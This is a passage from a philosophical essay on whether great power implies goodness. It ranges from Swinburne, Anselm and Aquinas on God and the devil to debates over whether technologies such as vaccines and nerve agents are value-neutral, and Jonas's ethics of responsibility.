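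Mawson had tried to block this by arguing that only an omnipotent being could lack the liability to do evil, and that there cannot be two omnipotent beings. God therefore had to create people who could go wrong or create nobody. On this view, the freedom to do evil is an unavoidable defect of anything God makes rather than a precious gift. Believers who value human freedom for its own sake may find that hard to accept.

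Morriston offered believers two possible responses. Like Pike, they can say that God is omnipotent and in fact perfectly good, though not necessarily so. Or they can say that God is necessarily good and has only as much power as his goodness allows, which would still be enough to create a world and defeat evil in the end. Morriston's intuitions kept changing about whether a God who can't do evil is greater than one who could but never would, though Seneca might have preferred the second.

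### Swinburne's derivation and an evil god

Garcia, in *The Essential Moral Perfection of God*, argues that Pike's position is unstable. She claims that a being who necessarily exists and is necessarily omnipotent and omniscient could not merely happen to be good or bad, but must be good by nature or evil by nature. She recommends the first option because the second seems unattractive. But this doesn't show that the second is impossible, and believers need a reason to think that an omnipotent being could not be evil by nature.

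The British philosopher Richard Swinburne offered one in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977). Put simply, he argued as follows:

1. A perfectly free being acts only for reasons, because no irrational desire or outside cause pushes him towards anything.
2. An omniscient being knows which acts are wrong.
3. Anyone who sees that an act is wrong sees that he has an overriding reason not to do it.
4. A being who is both perfectly free and omniscient therefore cannot do wrong.

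None of these steps relies on omnipotence. Swinburne weakened the definition of omnipotence to make it compatible with the conclusion, so that an omnipotent being need not be able to do what it believes it has overriding reason not to do. On his account, God is good because of what he knows and because nothing distracts him from it.

The argument depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Without such truths, an omniscient being would have none to know. The argument also requires a stronger claim about motives than motivational internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has at least some motive to do it. A person can have such a motive and still act against it, as Mr A did when he killed his wife. Swinburne needs the wrongness of an act to outweigh every reason in its favour, and he needs a perfectly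 free being always to follow the stronger reason.

Philosophers who follow David Hume deny that knowledge can move anyone to act without a desire. If they are right, a God with no desires would know that he ought to save the child from hell but would feel no inclination to do that or anything else. If God does have desires, Swinburne has to explain why they are kind. He would reply that malice is irrational and kindness is not, because the child's suffering really is a reason to help her. A Humean would say that this assumes what Swinburne set out to prove. The same dispute arises over the orthogonality thesis about intelligence.

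In "The Evil-God Challenge" (2010), another British philosopher, Stephen Law, imagined a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and as wicked as possible. Most people would say that such a god obviously does not exist, because the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty. Law pointed out that a defender of the evil god could adapt the excuses usually made for a good God who allows suffering. Perhaps the evil god gives us free will because cruelty is worse when it is freely chosen, and has to put up with some kindness as a result. Perhaps he gives us healthy bodies so that we will suffer as they fail, and children so that we will have somebody to grieve for. Law argued that if these excuses don't make an evil god believable, the matching ones should not make a good God believable either.

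Law's challenge is about evidence, and Swinburne's argument seems to make evidence unnecessary. If an omniscient and perfectly free being has to be good, we can rule out an evil god without weighing the good in the world. Law anticipated this kind of reply. Even if an evil god is impossible, we can still ask whether the good things in the world would have been enough to rule him out if we hadn't known that. If so, believers have to explain why the bad things don't count in the same way against a good God.

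Law's evil god also does not contradict himself in any obvious way. He knows that torture is wrong and enjoys it for that reason. Anyone who thinks he is impossible must hold that nobody could see so clearly that an act is wrong and still prefer it. Giving him more power makes this no harder to believe, since power only helps him get what he already wants. Complete power does not by itself include goodness, and an almighty being must be good only if knowing what is good is enough to make him choose it.

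## Great powers in wicked hands

Many of the theologians who argued that God could not do wrong also believed in the devil. They thought he had been one of the mightiest angels and had lost his goodness but kept his strength. John Cassian, a monk who died in the fifth century, wrote in *How by reason of pride Lucifer was turned from an archangel into a devil* that pride alone had brought down a being of such power. He warned his readers, who were much weaker, to be on their guard.

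These theologians held that power and goodness are inseparable in God, but that a creature can have one without the other. This section is about whether great power in a creature is evidence of goodness. Anyone who trusts a healer's teaching because he can heal assumes that it is.

### How a good angel could turn

The devil's fall is hard to explain because nothing seems to have caused it. God had made him good, no tempter existed yet, and his mind worked perfectly. In *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue from the 1080s, Anselm has a student raise the problem. The student argues that a creature has only what God gives it, so if the devil did not persevere in goodness, it seems that God did not give him perseverance, and then God is to blame.

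The teacher answers that God did not give the gift, because the devil did not take it. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, illustrates this with a man who offers his friend a horse. If the friend refuses, the man has not given him a horse, but that is the friend's doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury (1033—1109)* explains that Anselm compares the devil to a miser who wants to keep his money but parts with it because he wants bread more. In the same way, the devil let go of justice to get something else.

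Anselm said that the devil wanted a real benefit, which God later gave to the angels who stayed good, but did not specify what it was. Aquinas agreed in the third article of question 63 of the *Summa Theologiae*, and suggested that the devil wanted to reach the highest happiness by his own natural powers instead of receiving it from God. Elsewhere in question 63, he added that such a sin requires only a failure to consider the rule, not ignorance. For example, someone might pray, which is good, while ignoring the order of prayer the Church has laid down.

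To show how an angel could make such a choice, Anselm imagined God building one piece by piece. Haratine, in *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness*, follows the stages:

1. God gives the angel the power to will but no inclination towards anything. It wills nothing, because it has nothing to start from.
2. God adds an inclination towards happiness. The angel now does everything for the sake of happiness and cannot do otherwise, so it is no more just or unjust than a horse eating grass.
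3. God gives it an inclination towards justice instead. It now cannot will anything unjust, so it deserves no credit for being good.
4. God gives it both inclinations. The angel can now want a benefit and see that it ought not to have it. It can be just, and it can also abandon justice.

On this account an angel can deserve praise for its justice only if it was also able to give justice up.

Scholars disagree about what the inclination towards justice does. Some think it only restrains the pursuit of happiness, and that the angel still does everything for its own happiness. On this view, the devil miscalculated, as Socrates thought tyrants do. Haratine argues that justice is a separate end, which an angel can pursue for its own sake. Anselm wrote that nobody wills anything without seeing some advantage in it, but he was describing the stage at which the angel has only the inclination towards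 happiness. If Haratine is right, the devil could have known exactly what justice required and still preferred his own advantage.

Anselm's final answer to why the devil chose as he did was "Simply because he willed it". Wood finds this unsatisfying. If a rich man offered you a choice between a fortune and a jump from a high window, your freedom to jump would not explain why you jumped. Wood accepts that the devil was choosing between two real goods, but the one he chose should have looked as minor beside obeying God as a slice of cake beside a fortune.

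The philosopher Scott MacDonald suggested that the devil failed to think about God's goodness when he chose, much as a man might go for coffee with a colleague and forget that he had promised to take his children to the park. Wood replies that this explanation works only for small matters. We would not believe that a regular visitor to the Louvre tried to steal the *Mona Lisa* because he didn't think about the guards. Anselm added, late in the dialogue, that the devil knew he would deserve punishment but could not know that God would actually punish him. This makes the devil's choice less mad, but it also makes him slightly ignorant.

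### What the demons still know

The devil would be a poor example of great power without goodness if the fall had ruined his mind. In *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened by privation of the knowledge of all truth*, Aquinas held that the demons kept all their natural knowledge. He reasoned that an angel is simply a mind, with no part that God could remove as punishment, as a judge might have a man's hand cut off. The demons also kept some knowledge of God's secrets, though less than the good angels have. Aquinas thought they would never have brought about the crucifixion if they had fully understood who Jesus was. They completely lost the kind of knowledge that makes the knower love God.

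A demon understands fire, metals and human weakness as well as it did before it fell. Augustine called the good angels' knowledge of created things "evening" knowledge. Aquinas kept that term and called the same knowledge in demons "nocturnal". A good angel and a demon may know the same facts about a river, but only the good angel praises God for it.

A defender of Socrates could reply that the demons lack the kind of knowledge that matters, loving knowledge, and that nobody who had it could be wicked. But Aquinas thought this knowledge came by grace, so a demon could study nature for thousands of years without getting any closer to it. He would not need it to forge a sword or mix a poison. Technological power therefore does not depend on loving knowledge, even if that knowledge guarantees goodness.

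### Whether a lack can do so much

Augustine, and later Anselm and Aquinas, held that evil is a lack of good, as blindness is a lack of sight. Philosophers call this the privation theory. Augustine used it to explain how evil could exist in a world that a good God had made. If everything that exists is good insofar as it exists, then God made nothing evil, and evil is only a lack in what he made.

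The devil does not seem to be a mere absence of good. Anselm's student complains that when justice leaves a soul, violent feelings take it over like a cruel master and force it to labour at exhausting crimes. He says it would be astonishing if an absence did all this.

Anselm answered by comparing injustice to a ship's missing rudder. Wind and waves drive the ship aground, but people blame the missing rudder because a rudder would have prevented this. Similarly, injustice does nothing by itself; the damage comes from a person's desires, which justice would have controlled. Anselm also denied that wicked people are any less real than good ones. A will that turns from giving to stealing exists just as much as one that turns the other way.

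Williams concludes in *Be anxious for nothing* that after Anselm, "there is not much left of the privation theory". Depraved desires exist and have effects, so they can explain the harm without appeal to an absence of good.

The ship comparison also fits some wrongdoers better than others. It may suit a drunkard who drifts into wrongdoing, but it suits the devil and the bribed engineer less well, because they acted deliberately. Anselm could say that the devil is guided by his inclination towards advantage, with an excellent mind to help him. That is a consistent account of strong and effective evil, in which everything that makes the devil effective is a good thing God gave him and only justice is missing. But the missing justice then explains only why his actions are evil. How much harm he can do depends on how clever and strong he is.

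Cruelty for its own sake is harder to explain on Anselm's view, because he thought that people want only what they consider just or beneficial. In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalled stealing pears with his friends as a boy. He had better pears of his own, and they threw most of the stolen ones to the pigs. He first said that he had loved the wrongdoing itself. Then he looked for some good he might have been seeking, and suggested that he had enjoyed breaking the law unpunished because it gave him a dim likeness of God's omnipotence. If so, even seemingly pointless mischief aims at something good, namely power.

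### Justice first, power afterwards

In the thirteenth book of *On the Trinity*, available in English on the Catholic website New Advent, Augustine called the devil a lover of power who had deserted justice and attacked it. He thought that the more people care about power and the less they care about justice, the more they resemble the devil.

Augustine thought a good will should come before power, though he did not think power was bad. He held that happiness requires both wanting the right things and having the power to get them. Most people who cannot have both would rather have the power, which he considered perverse. Someone who wants something wicked is already wretched, and having the power to get it makes him more wretched. Someone who wants only good things already has one part of happiness, even if he cannot get them, and he will be happy if power comes later.

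Augustine believed that God himself put justice before power. God could have rescued human beings from the devil by force, but he preferred to do it justly. The devil held sinners as debtors, but he had no claim on Christ, who had never sinned, and he lost his right to the others by killing Christ. Christ used his power only afterwards, when he rose from the dead. Augustine added that Christ had to be God for people to see that he had put justice first. If he had been only a man, they would have assumed that he died because he could not prevent it. On this reasoning, restraint is good evidence of justice only in someone who has the power to act otherwise.

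Augustine wrote that mortals should hold on to justice, and God will give them power when they are immortal. Until then they should seek power over their own vices, which few people want, though many want power over others. Someone who expects no other life will find this advice harder to accept, because a just person without power cannot stop a massacre. The advice also requires people to know when they are just enough to be trusted with power, which the Swiss students who became selfish leaders presumably misjudged.

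### Wonders as evidence

In Exodus, Aaron throws down his staff in front of Pharaoh and it turns into a snake. Pharaoh's magicians do the same with theirs, but Aaron's swallows them. The magicians also turn water into blood and produce frogs. They fail only when they try to produce gnats, and then they tell Pharaoh that this is the finger of God. Augustine suggested in the third book of *On the Trinity* that demons had helped the magicians by using seeds hidden in nature, much as farmers raise crops that they did not create. On that view, the magicians had an advanced technology, though Aaron's power was greater.

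The magicians' test compared the two sides' power. Pharaoh might learn from it whose god was stronger, but not whose god was good, because a wicked magician who could make gnats would have passed it.

Deuteronomy 13 judges prophets by a different standard. If a prophet predicts a sign that comes true and then tells people to worship other gods, they must not listen to him, because God is testing them. The law accepts that the sign happened, and condemns the prophet for what he tells people to do.

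The rabbis disagreed about whether God would let a false prophet work real miracles. According to the Babylonian Talmud, Rabbi Yose the Galilean said that people must refuse such a prophet even if he makes the sun stand still. Rabbi Akiva could not believe that God would stop the sun for a wrongdoer. He thought the law concerned someone who was a true prophet when he gave the sign and became a false one afterwards. Akiva's reading keeps a link between power and goodness, but it still means that a past sign doesn't prove a prophet can be trusted now.

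The medieval philosopher Maimonides thought that signs were weak evidence even for Moses. He wrote that anyone who believes because of a sign will still suspect magic, and that the Israelites believed in Moses because they heard God speak to him at Sinai.

In Matthew 7, Jesus describes people who will remind him at the last judgement that they prophesied, drove out demons and did many mighty works in his name. He does not accuse them of lying, but says he will tell them he never knew them and send them away as evildoers. Shortly before, he tells his listeners to recognise false prophets by their fruits, as they would a tree, and says that only those who do his Father's will can enter the kingdom of heaven. "Fruits" must therefore mean how people live, since the evildoers had performed many miracles.

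In Acts 8, Simon Magus was a magician in Samaria who had amazed people so much that they called him the great power of God. After becoming a Christian, he saw the apostles Peter and John give people the Holy Spirit by laying hands on them, and he offered them money for the same ability. Simon had mistaken this ability for technological power, which one person can sell to another. Peter judged him by his motive, telling him that his heart was not right and that nobody could buy God's gift. Christians later named the buying and selling of church offices "simony" after Simon.

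Aquinas tried to reconcile such cases in *Whether the wicked can work miracles*. He began with biblical objections, including that God does not listen to sinners and that faith without works is dead. He answered that demons can create illusions, or use natural causes that people do not understand, but cannot work true miracles. God can work a true miracle through a wicked man, just as a living man can use a dead stick. God may do this to confirm a true doctrine, whatever the preacher's character. But when God works a miracle to prove that someone is holy, that person really is a saint.

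On this account, a miracle proves whatever God meant it to prove. But an onlooker cannot tell what God meant, or whether a demon is responsible. He has to judge the preacher's doctrine and life by other means, and once he has done that, the miracle is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Muslim theologians gave different names to wonders that might look exactly alike. A *mu'jiza* is a miracle that supports a prophet's claim to be one and that his opponents cannot match. A *karama* is a wonder that God grants to a saint, who does not claim to be a prophet. *Istidraj*, from a Qur'anic phrase about leading unbelievers on by degrees, refers to wonders and successes that God grants to the wicked, who become bolder and earn a worse punishment. The *Fiqh Akbar*, a creed that many Muslims attribute to the eighth-century jurist Abu Hanifa, names Pharaoh, the false messiah and Iblis, the devil who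 refused to bow to Adam, as enemies of God who are deceived when he gives them what they ask for.

Followers of al-Ash'ari used a story about a royal court to explain what a prophet's miracle proves. A man says he is the king's messenger and, to prove it, asks the king to do something the king never does, such as standing up and sitting down again. If the king does it, everyone knows that the man is telling the truth. The king's action does not by itself show that the messenger is kind. The Ash'arites also had trouble saying why God would not perform a miracle for an impostor, since they held that nothing God does can be wrong. The Mu'tazilites could say that God would never deceive people this way. Most of them denied that saints work wonders, because they thought such wonders would make a prophet's miracles useless as proof.

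Muslims judged wonder-workers who did not claim to be prophets by their conduct. The ninth-century mystic Abu Yazid al-Bistami reportedly warned people not to be fooled by a man who could sit in the air until they had seen whether he kept God's commandments. The wonder-worker himself also had reason to fear *istidraj*, because he could not tell from his wonders whether God was rewarding him or leading him toward ruin.

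### Cain's family, Babel and the Watchers

Other stories connect wickedness with ordinary crafts. In Genesis 4, Cain murders his brother and later builds the first city. His descendant Lamech has three sons: Jabal, the ancestor of herders who live in tents; Jubal, the ancestor of musicians; and Tubal-cain, who works bronze and iron. Lamech then boasts to his wives that he has killed a man for wounding him.

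The medieval commentator Rashi, following earlier rabbis, explained Tubal-cain's name as a pun meaning that he improved on Cain's work by making weapons for murderers. But Genesis does not criticize the smith or his brother's lyre. Metalwork itself cannot be at fault, since in Exodus God gives the craftsman Bezalel the skill to work gold, silver and bronze for a holy tent.

In Genesis 11, people learn to bake bricks, and at Babel they start to build a city with a tower that will reach the heavens. God says that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, so he confuses their language and scatters them. Most commentators have faulted the builders' motives. The builders want to make a name for themselves and to stay together, although God had told Noah's family to fill the earth. The Jewish historian Josephus blamed a tyrant, Nimrod, who wanted a tower too high for another flood to reach.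 *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval Jewish work, adds that nobody cared when a man fell to his death, but the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell.

On these readings, the problem was the builders' motives, not their bricks. Yet God took away the common language that had made them powerful instead of trying to improve their motives. This makes sense if bad motives are more dangerous in people who can do more.

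*1 Enoch*, a Jewish work whose oldest parts date from the third century BC, puts more blame on the crafts themselves. Two hundred angels, called the Watchers, come down to earth because they desire human women. One of their leaders, Azazel, teaches men to make swords, knives, shields and breastplates, and introduces them to metals, jewellery and eye make-up. Other Watchers teach spells and astrology. God says that Azazel's teaching has corrupted the whole earth. A later chapter also blames a fallen angel for teaching people to write with ink and paper.

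But the Watchers wanted the women, and swore an oath to take them, before they taught anyone. In *Jubilees*, a related Jewish work, they originally come down to teach people justice. Another part of *1 Enoch* says that people created sin themselves and that nobody sent it into the world. These passages trace the fault to what angels and people wanted. Even so, the men Azazel taught to make swords could kill more people than before, whatever his reasons for teaching them.

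Near the end of *The City of God*, Augustine listed the arts that humans kept after the Fall, including farming, navigation and medicine, but also poisons, weapons and machines of war. He admired the ingenuity behind all of them, but explained that he was praising the natural powers of the mind, not the virtues by which people live well. An effective poison is therefore evidence that its inventor was clever, but not that he was good. Augustine had more reason than most people to treat power as a sign of goodness, because he believed that all power comes from a good God. If even he did not, great power alone is no reason to trust the creature that holds it.

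## Whether tools are neutral, and who answers for them

In *The City of God*, Augustine admired the ingenuity of people who invent poisons, and he remarked that even a poison becomes a medicine when used properly. If all tools work like that, a tool gives its owner only power, and whether the result is good depends wholly on the owner. This section tests that claim, and then the claim that people who gain new power also gain new duties.

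Vaccines and nerve agents are good test cases for both claims because almost everyone welcomes vaccines and wishes nerve agents did not exist. A vaccine trains the body to fight a germ it has not yet encountered. A nerve agent such as sarin blocks an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax, and its victims suffocate.

### Daedalus and the neutral tool

In *Of the Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609), the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon read the Greek myth of Daedalus as an allegory of the mechanical arts, which he wrote "serve as well to produce as to prevent mischief". Daedalus, a craftsman, goes into exile for murdering a rival, and foreign kings are delighted to have him. He helps to bring about the birth of the Minotaur, a monster that eats young people, but he also builds a labyrinth to keep it in and invents the thread that leads people out. Bacon wrote that the mechanical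 arts supply religion, cities and daily life with much that is useful, but also supply poisons, guns and engines of war, which he thought crueller than the Minotaur.

Bacon did not think governments could do much about this, because a banished craftsman finds admirers abroad and people go on practising forbidden arts in secret. He put more trust in the vanity of bad inventors, who promise too much and fail, like Daedalus's son Icarus. But some harmful inventions, such as sarin, do what their makers promise. Against these, Bacon could offer only the thread, a second invention that undoes the first. Atropine does this for some victims of sarin, if they are injected in time. Studer (1998), in *Francis Bacon on the Political Dangers of Scientific Progress*, takes the Daedalus fable as evidence that Bacon, a great promoter of science, was not naive about how people would use it.

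Bacon was describing Daedalus's art as a whole, which is a two-way power, as medicine is. The value-neutrality thesis is about each thing that such an art produces. It holds that made things carry no values of their own and that only their use is good or bad. The philosopher Sybren Heyndels noted in 2023 that explicit defences of it are hard to find, and named Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument in three steps:

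1. If a made thing contains values in more than a trivial sense, we must be able to identify them by examining it.
2. We cannot identify values in this way.
3. Made things therefore contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

In support of the second step, Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, imagined looking for a planner's values in the drawings of a road bridge. Someone might point to the figure for its height, but the drawings contain many figures, and nothing in them shows that the height is a value while the depth of the roadbed is only a measurement. He asked how much values weigh and what colour they are. Similarly, a chemist who analysed sarin would find phosphorus and fluorine but no malice.

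Miller rejects both premises. A blind woman may love archery and collect mementoes of great archers without being able to recognise a good archer, so a value can be present where she cannot detect it. And identifying something usually takes reasoning as well as looking. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson would not have found the electron in his experiments. He would have seen only that water drops behave oddly near charged plates. Miller thinks we find the values in a bridge in a similar way, by asking why anyone would have built it like that.

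### What a tool favours

Few tools are as adaptable as a knife, which can peel an orange or kill a man. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, grants that guns may not kill people by themselves, but says they make one particular way of killing much more likely.

Pitt can accept that sarin makes it easy to kill a crowd and is useful for little else. That is a fact about chemistry, and someone still has to want to kill people. Even sarin has good uses, since laboratories need small amounts to test gas masks, and doctors have treated glaucoma with a close chemical relative. Vaccines can also be put to bad use, as they would be if an army planning to spread smallpox vaccinated its own soldiers first.

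The philosopher David Morrow gave Pitt a harder case, in a debate that Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess in *The Ethics of Technology*. Morrow took neutrality to mean that an invention does harm on balance only if its users want something bad. Suppose that every skipper in a fishing port buys a more powerful net. Each wants only to feed his family, and none can save the fish by holding back alone, so after a few years there are no fish. Vaccines can create a similar problem. When most children in a town are immune, a parent can skip his own child's vaccination to avoid a sore arm and rely on the other children's immunity. If enough parents do this, the disease returns. Good people can therefore do harm with a new tool that they would not have done without it. But the net can contribute to this harm simply by catching more fish, without having any values.

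Other critics point to things that make sense for only one purpose. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argued that a sea dike embodies the value of safety, because its function, keeping out floods, is hardly distinguishable from the good that people build it for. Eric Katz made the same argument about the Nazi death camps. Their furnaces had extra chambers to speed up cremation. They also had no ornament and mixed the ashes of different bodies, because the designers expected no mourners. Miller generalizes from such cases that a thing embodies a value if it has a function that is good or bad in itself, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features.

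Sarin meets this condition less clearly than one might expect. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, so there was once another reason to make such poisonous molecules. But there is no other reason to make an artillery shell that mixes two chemicals into sarin in flight. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, makes a similar distinction. States may keep toxic chemicals for peaceful or protective purposes, in amounts that fit those purposes, but they may not keep any device specifically designed to kill with them.

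A vaccine easily meets the condition, since nobody would weaken a germ and bottle it in doses except to protect people from the disease. Yet the army with the smallpox would be using its vaccine exactly as the makers intended, so a purpose that is good in itself can still serve a larger one that is wicked.

Miller thinks it matters in practice whether the evil lies in the object. If death camps were neutral, he argues, engineers would have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones before refusing to build them, whereas nobody thinks we should weigh the benefits of slavery. This argument seems hasty, because Pitt claims that values lie outside the object, not that its good and bad uses are evenly balanced. He could say that building a gas chamber for people is itself a wicked act.

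Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in 1980 that some things favour particular social arrangements. In his best-known example, the planner Robert Moses made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, in order to keep black New Yorkers, who often relied on buses, away from the beaches. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges corrected this story in 1999. The law already kept buses and lorries off American parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them, and a planner who expects only cars has an innocent reason to build low. Miller uses the story without taking a side on whether it is true. But if Joerges was right, the bridges fail Miller's test, because something else could reasonably justify their height.

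One of Winner's better examples is a tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that only large farms could afford. In little more than ten years, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. This could happen even if nobody disliked small farmers. Winner also thought that an atom bomb requires a strict chain of command, whoever owns it. A stock of sarin requires guards and secrecy for the same reason, while a vaccine requires refrigerators, good records and people who trust the nurse. But both dictatorships and democracies have run successful vaccination campaigns, so a vaccine favours good organisation more than it favours any form of government.

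Pitt would call all of this trivial, because every human decision reflects somebody's values, including decisions about bridges. Miller replies that values last longer when people build them into steel and concrete. The builders of the New York subway filled it with stairs. Attitudes toward disabled people can change in a generation, but making the whole subway accessible to people who cannot climb stairs would now mean digging much of it up.

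The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek made the most ambitious objection, arguing that tools change how people see the world and what they think they can do. A gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the person facing him a potential victim, so it is a mistake to attribute a shooting to the gun alone or the man alone. An essay from Santa Clara University makes a similar point about habit, that owning a gun does not compel anyone to kill but can incline the owner to act in certain ways.

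Miller is sympathetic but doubts that everyone feels this. He carried a rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and to him it was like a heavy broomstick. The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt he had become a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Both accounts may be accurate. If so, a gun affects a bored conscript and a frightened boy differently, and we cannot predict its effect from the gun alone.

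The same is true of the vaccine and the nerve agent. People who have a measles vaccine stop seeing measles as an ordinary part of childhood and start seeing each case as a failure. A general with a stock of sarin may start to see a rebel town as something he could empty overnight, though another general would see the same stock as a disposal problem. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg observes that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. That can be true even if most gun owners feel as Miller did, because everyone else has to allow for the few who don't.

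### Inheriting a purpose and having a character

Pope Leo XIV went further than most of these critics in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a letter setting out Catholic teaching on the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He held that technology is not evil in the abstract but is never neutral in practice, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

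The first half of this agrees with the commentators who blamed the builders of Babel and not their bricks. The second half extends blame and credit to more people than Pitt, who looked mainly at users, or Winner, who looked mainly at designers. The people who pay for research decide whether chemists work on malaria or baldness, and regulators decide how much risk a patient may run. A vaccine that reaches only rich countries may be chemically identical to one that reaches everybody. The difference lies in what financiers and governments did, which is what "in practice" adds to the claim.

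A technology cannot literally take on anyone's character, because a vial of vaccine does not judge, want or do anything. Its makers can give it a purpose, but that purpose may not reflect their character. A greedy firm can produce an excellent vaccine, and its greed will raise the price without making the vaccine less effective. Schrader wanted to protect crops from insects, but his good intention did not make his chemicals less deadly to people.

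Tools are more useful for some ends than for others, and they reflect what their makers wanted, so in those senses they are not neutral. They are neutral in that they have no virtues or vices. Owning something made for a good purpose does not make the owner share that purpose. For example, the owner of a warehouse full of vaccine may be waiting for an epidemic to drive up the price.

### From being able to being obliged

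New tools can change what people owe to one another. Miller recalls that in the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, a proper decision required one. Similarly, parents whose child caught measles in 1900 had usually done nothing wrong, but a health minister who leaves a safe vaccine in the warehouse today would need a strong justification.

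Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, thought that modern technology had changed people's duties on a much larger scale. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Ethics is about action, so if human action changes in kind, ethics has to change too.
2. Earlier ethics assumed that human beings could not do lasting harm to nature, and that the effects that matter lie close to the act. In Sophocles' play *Antigone*, the chorus marvels that man ploughs the earth year after year, yet the earth never tires.
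3. Modern technology has made both assumptions false. Its effects spread across the planet and pile up over time, and often nobody can reverse them.
4. People are responsible for what is in their power. They are therefore now responsible for the living world and for human beings who do not yet exist.
5. They have a duty to find out what their actions will do. But the ability to predict lags behind the ability to act, so they must also admit what they do not know and restrain themselves.
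6. The damage comes from what people do together, so these duties call for public policy as well as private virtue.

Sarin is a poor example of the new kind of power Jonas had in mind. The members of a Japanese sect who released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed people standing next to them, which the oldest laws against murder condemn. Jonas accepted that the old rules still hold for such acts. He was more concerned about millions of harmless-looking acts, such as burning fuel, whose effects add up over a century. Vaccination is a better example. A campaign that ended in 1980 rid the world of smallpox and changed the lives of everyone born since, none of whom could be consulted.

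The fourth step needs the most defence. Kant held that nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible, so "ought" implies "can". In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), his main work, Jonas reversed the direction and wrote that we ought because we act, and that we act because we can. He meant that modern powers are already at work, so whoever has them must look after whatever they affect. He did not mean that every ability creates a duty to use it, which would oblige a chemist who knew how to make sarin to make some. Berdinesen (2023) explains, in an essay with the same title as the book, that Jonas started from the belief that the promises of modern technology had turned into a threat.

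Jonas's model for this duty was a parent with a newborn child. The baby has done nothing for its parents and cannot bargain with them, but Jonas thought that the mere fact that it breathes obliges the people around it to care for it. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, calls this a reversal of older ideas of responsibility, in which subjects had to justify themselves to a more powerful God, sovereign or law. For Jonas, the powerful must justify themselves to the vulnerable. He wanted people to accept the same kind of duty to later generations. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, gives Jonas's principle as a rule to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth.

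Followers of Hume object that a fact about a baby cannot by itself produce a duty. The child is breathing and will die without milk, but it follows that you ought to feed it only if we already accept that the child's life matters. Jonas knew this objection and, according to Theis, held that only metaphysics, a theory of what there is and why, could take us from "is" to "ought". Few people who doubt that we have duties to babies will find the metaphysics easier to believe, but most people do not doubt it and need no further proof.

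Parents also differ from strangers in more than power. They brought the child into the world, and perhaps this is why they must care for it. A burglar who can open any lock in the street has no duty to guard the houses, although he could do it better than anyone. But if he hears a child trapped behind a door, he ought to open it, because he is the one who can. Power seems to determine who must act when there is already a reason for someone to act, but it does not supply the reason.

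The model fits future people least well because, unlike a newborn, people of the twenty-fifth century do not exist, and if we all stopped having children, they never would. According to the online journal Philosophy World Democracy, Jonas tried to avoid this problem by starting from the "Idea of Man". In his view, if there ought to be human beings at all, there ought to be future ones, and our duty is to that idea before it is to any person. The dissertation *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (2013) concludes that his argument for this is untenable as it stands, but that enough of it can be repaired to show that we must ensure humanity's survival. Even without that repair, we have a more modest duty not to harm the people who come after us. There will very probably be people in 2500, whether or not there ought to be, and anyone who buries leaking drums of poison where they will live has wronged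 them.

### Imagination and many hands

Jonas feared that people could not predict what their technology would do. Günther Anders, who had also studied under the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought that even when people can predict its effects exactly, they cannot picture them or feel anything adequate about them. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he observed that a person can fear his own death, but that feeling the fear of even ten others is too much for him. He later called his contemporaries inverted utopians because, he said, ordinary utopians cannot make what they imagine, while we cannot imagine what we make. A chemist who knows how much sarin kills one person can easily calculate how much would kill a hundred thousand, but his distress will not increase in proportion.

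Anders wanted people to practice stretching their imaginations. This might help some of them, but it is unclear how much it matters. Vaccine makers keep working even though they cannot picture the millions of people they save either. Knowing how many people are affected may be enough for a chemist who already cares about others, and vividly picturing the victims would not stop a chemist who wanted them to suffer.

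People also find it harder to feel responsible for a result when they have done only a small part of the work. In a sarin factory, a chemist improves the yield, an accountant approves an order for solvent and a driver delivers the drums, but none of them fires a shell. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it may be impossible to find one who did enough to be responsible for it in the ordinary way.

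The value-neutrality thesis can make it easier for people to avoid responsibility. Pitt defended it partly because he thought people who find values in machines will blame machines for what they did themselves. But Miller points out that arms dealers use the thesis to excuse themselves by claiming they sell neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task". He said his technicians had no scruples about their work because technology seemed morally neutral.

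One reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If two men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each has committed murder. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. If the accountant at the sarin factory knew what the solvent was for, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he only approved it.

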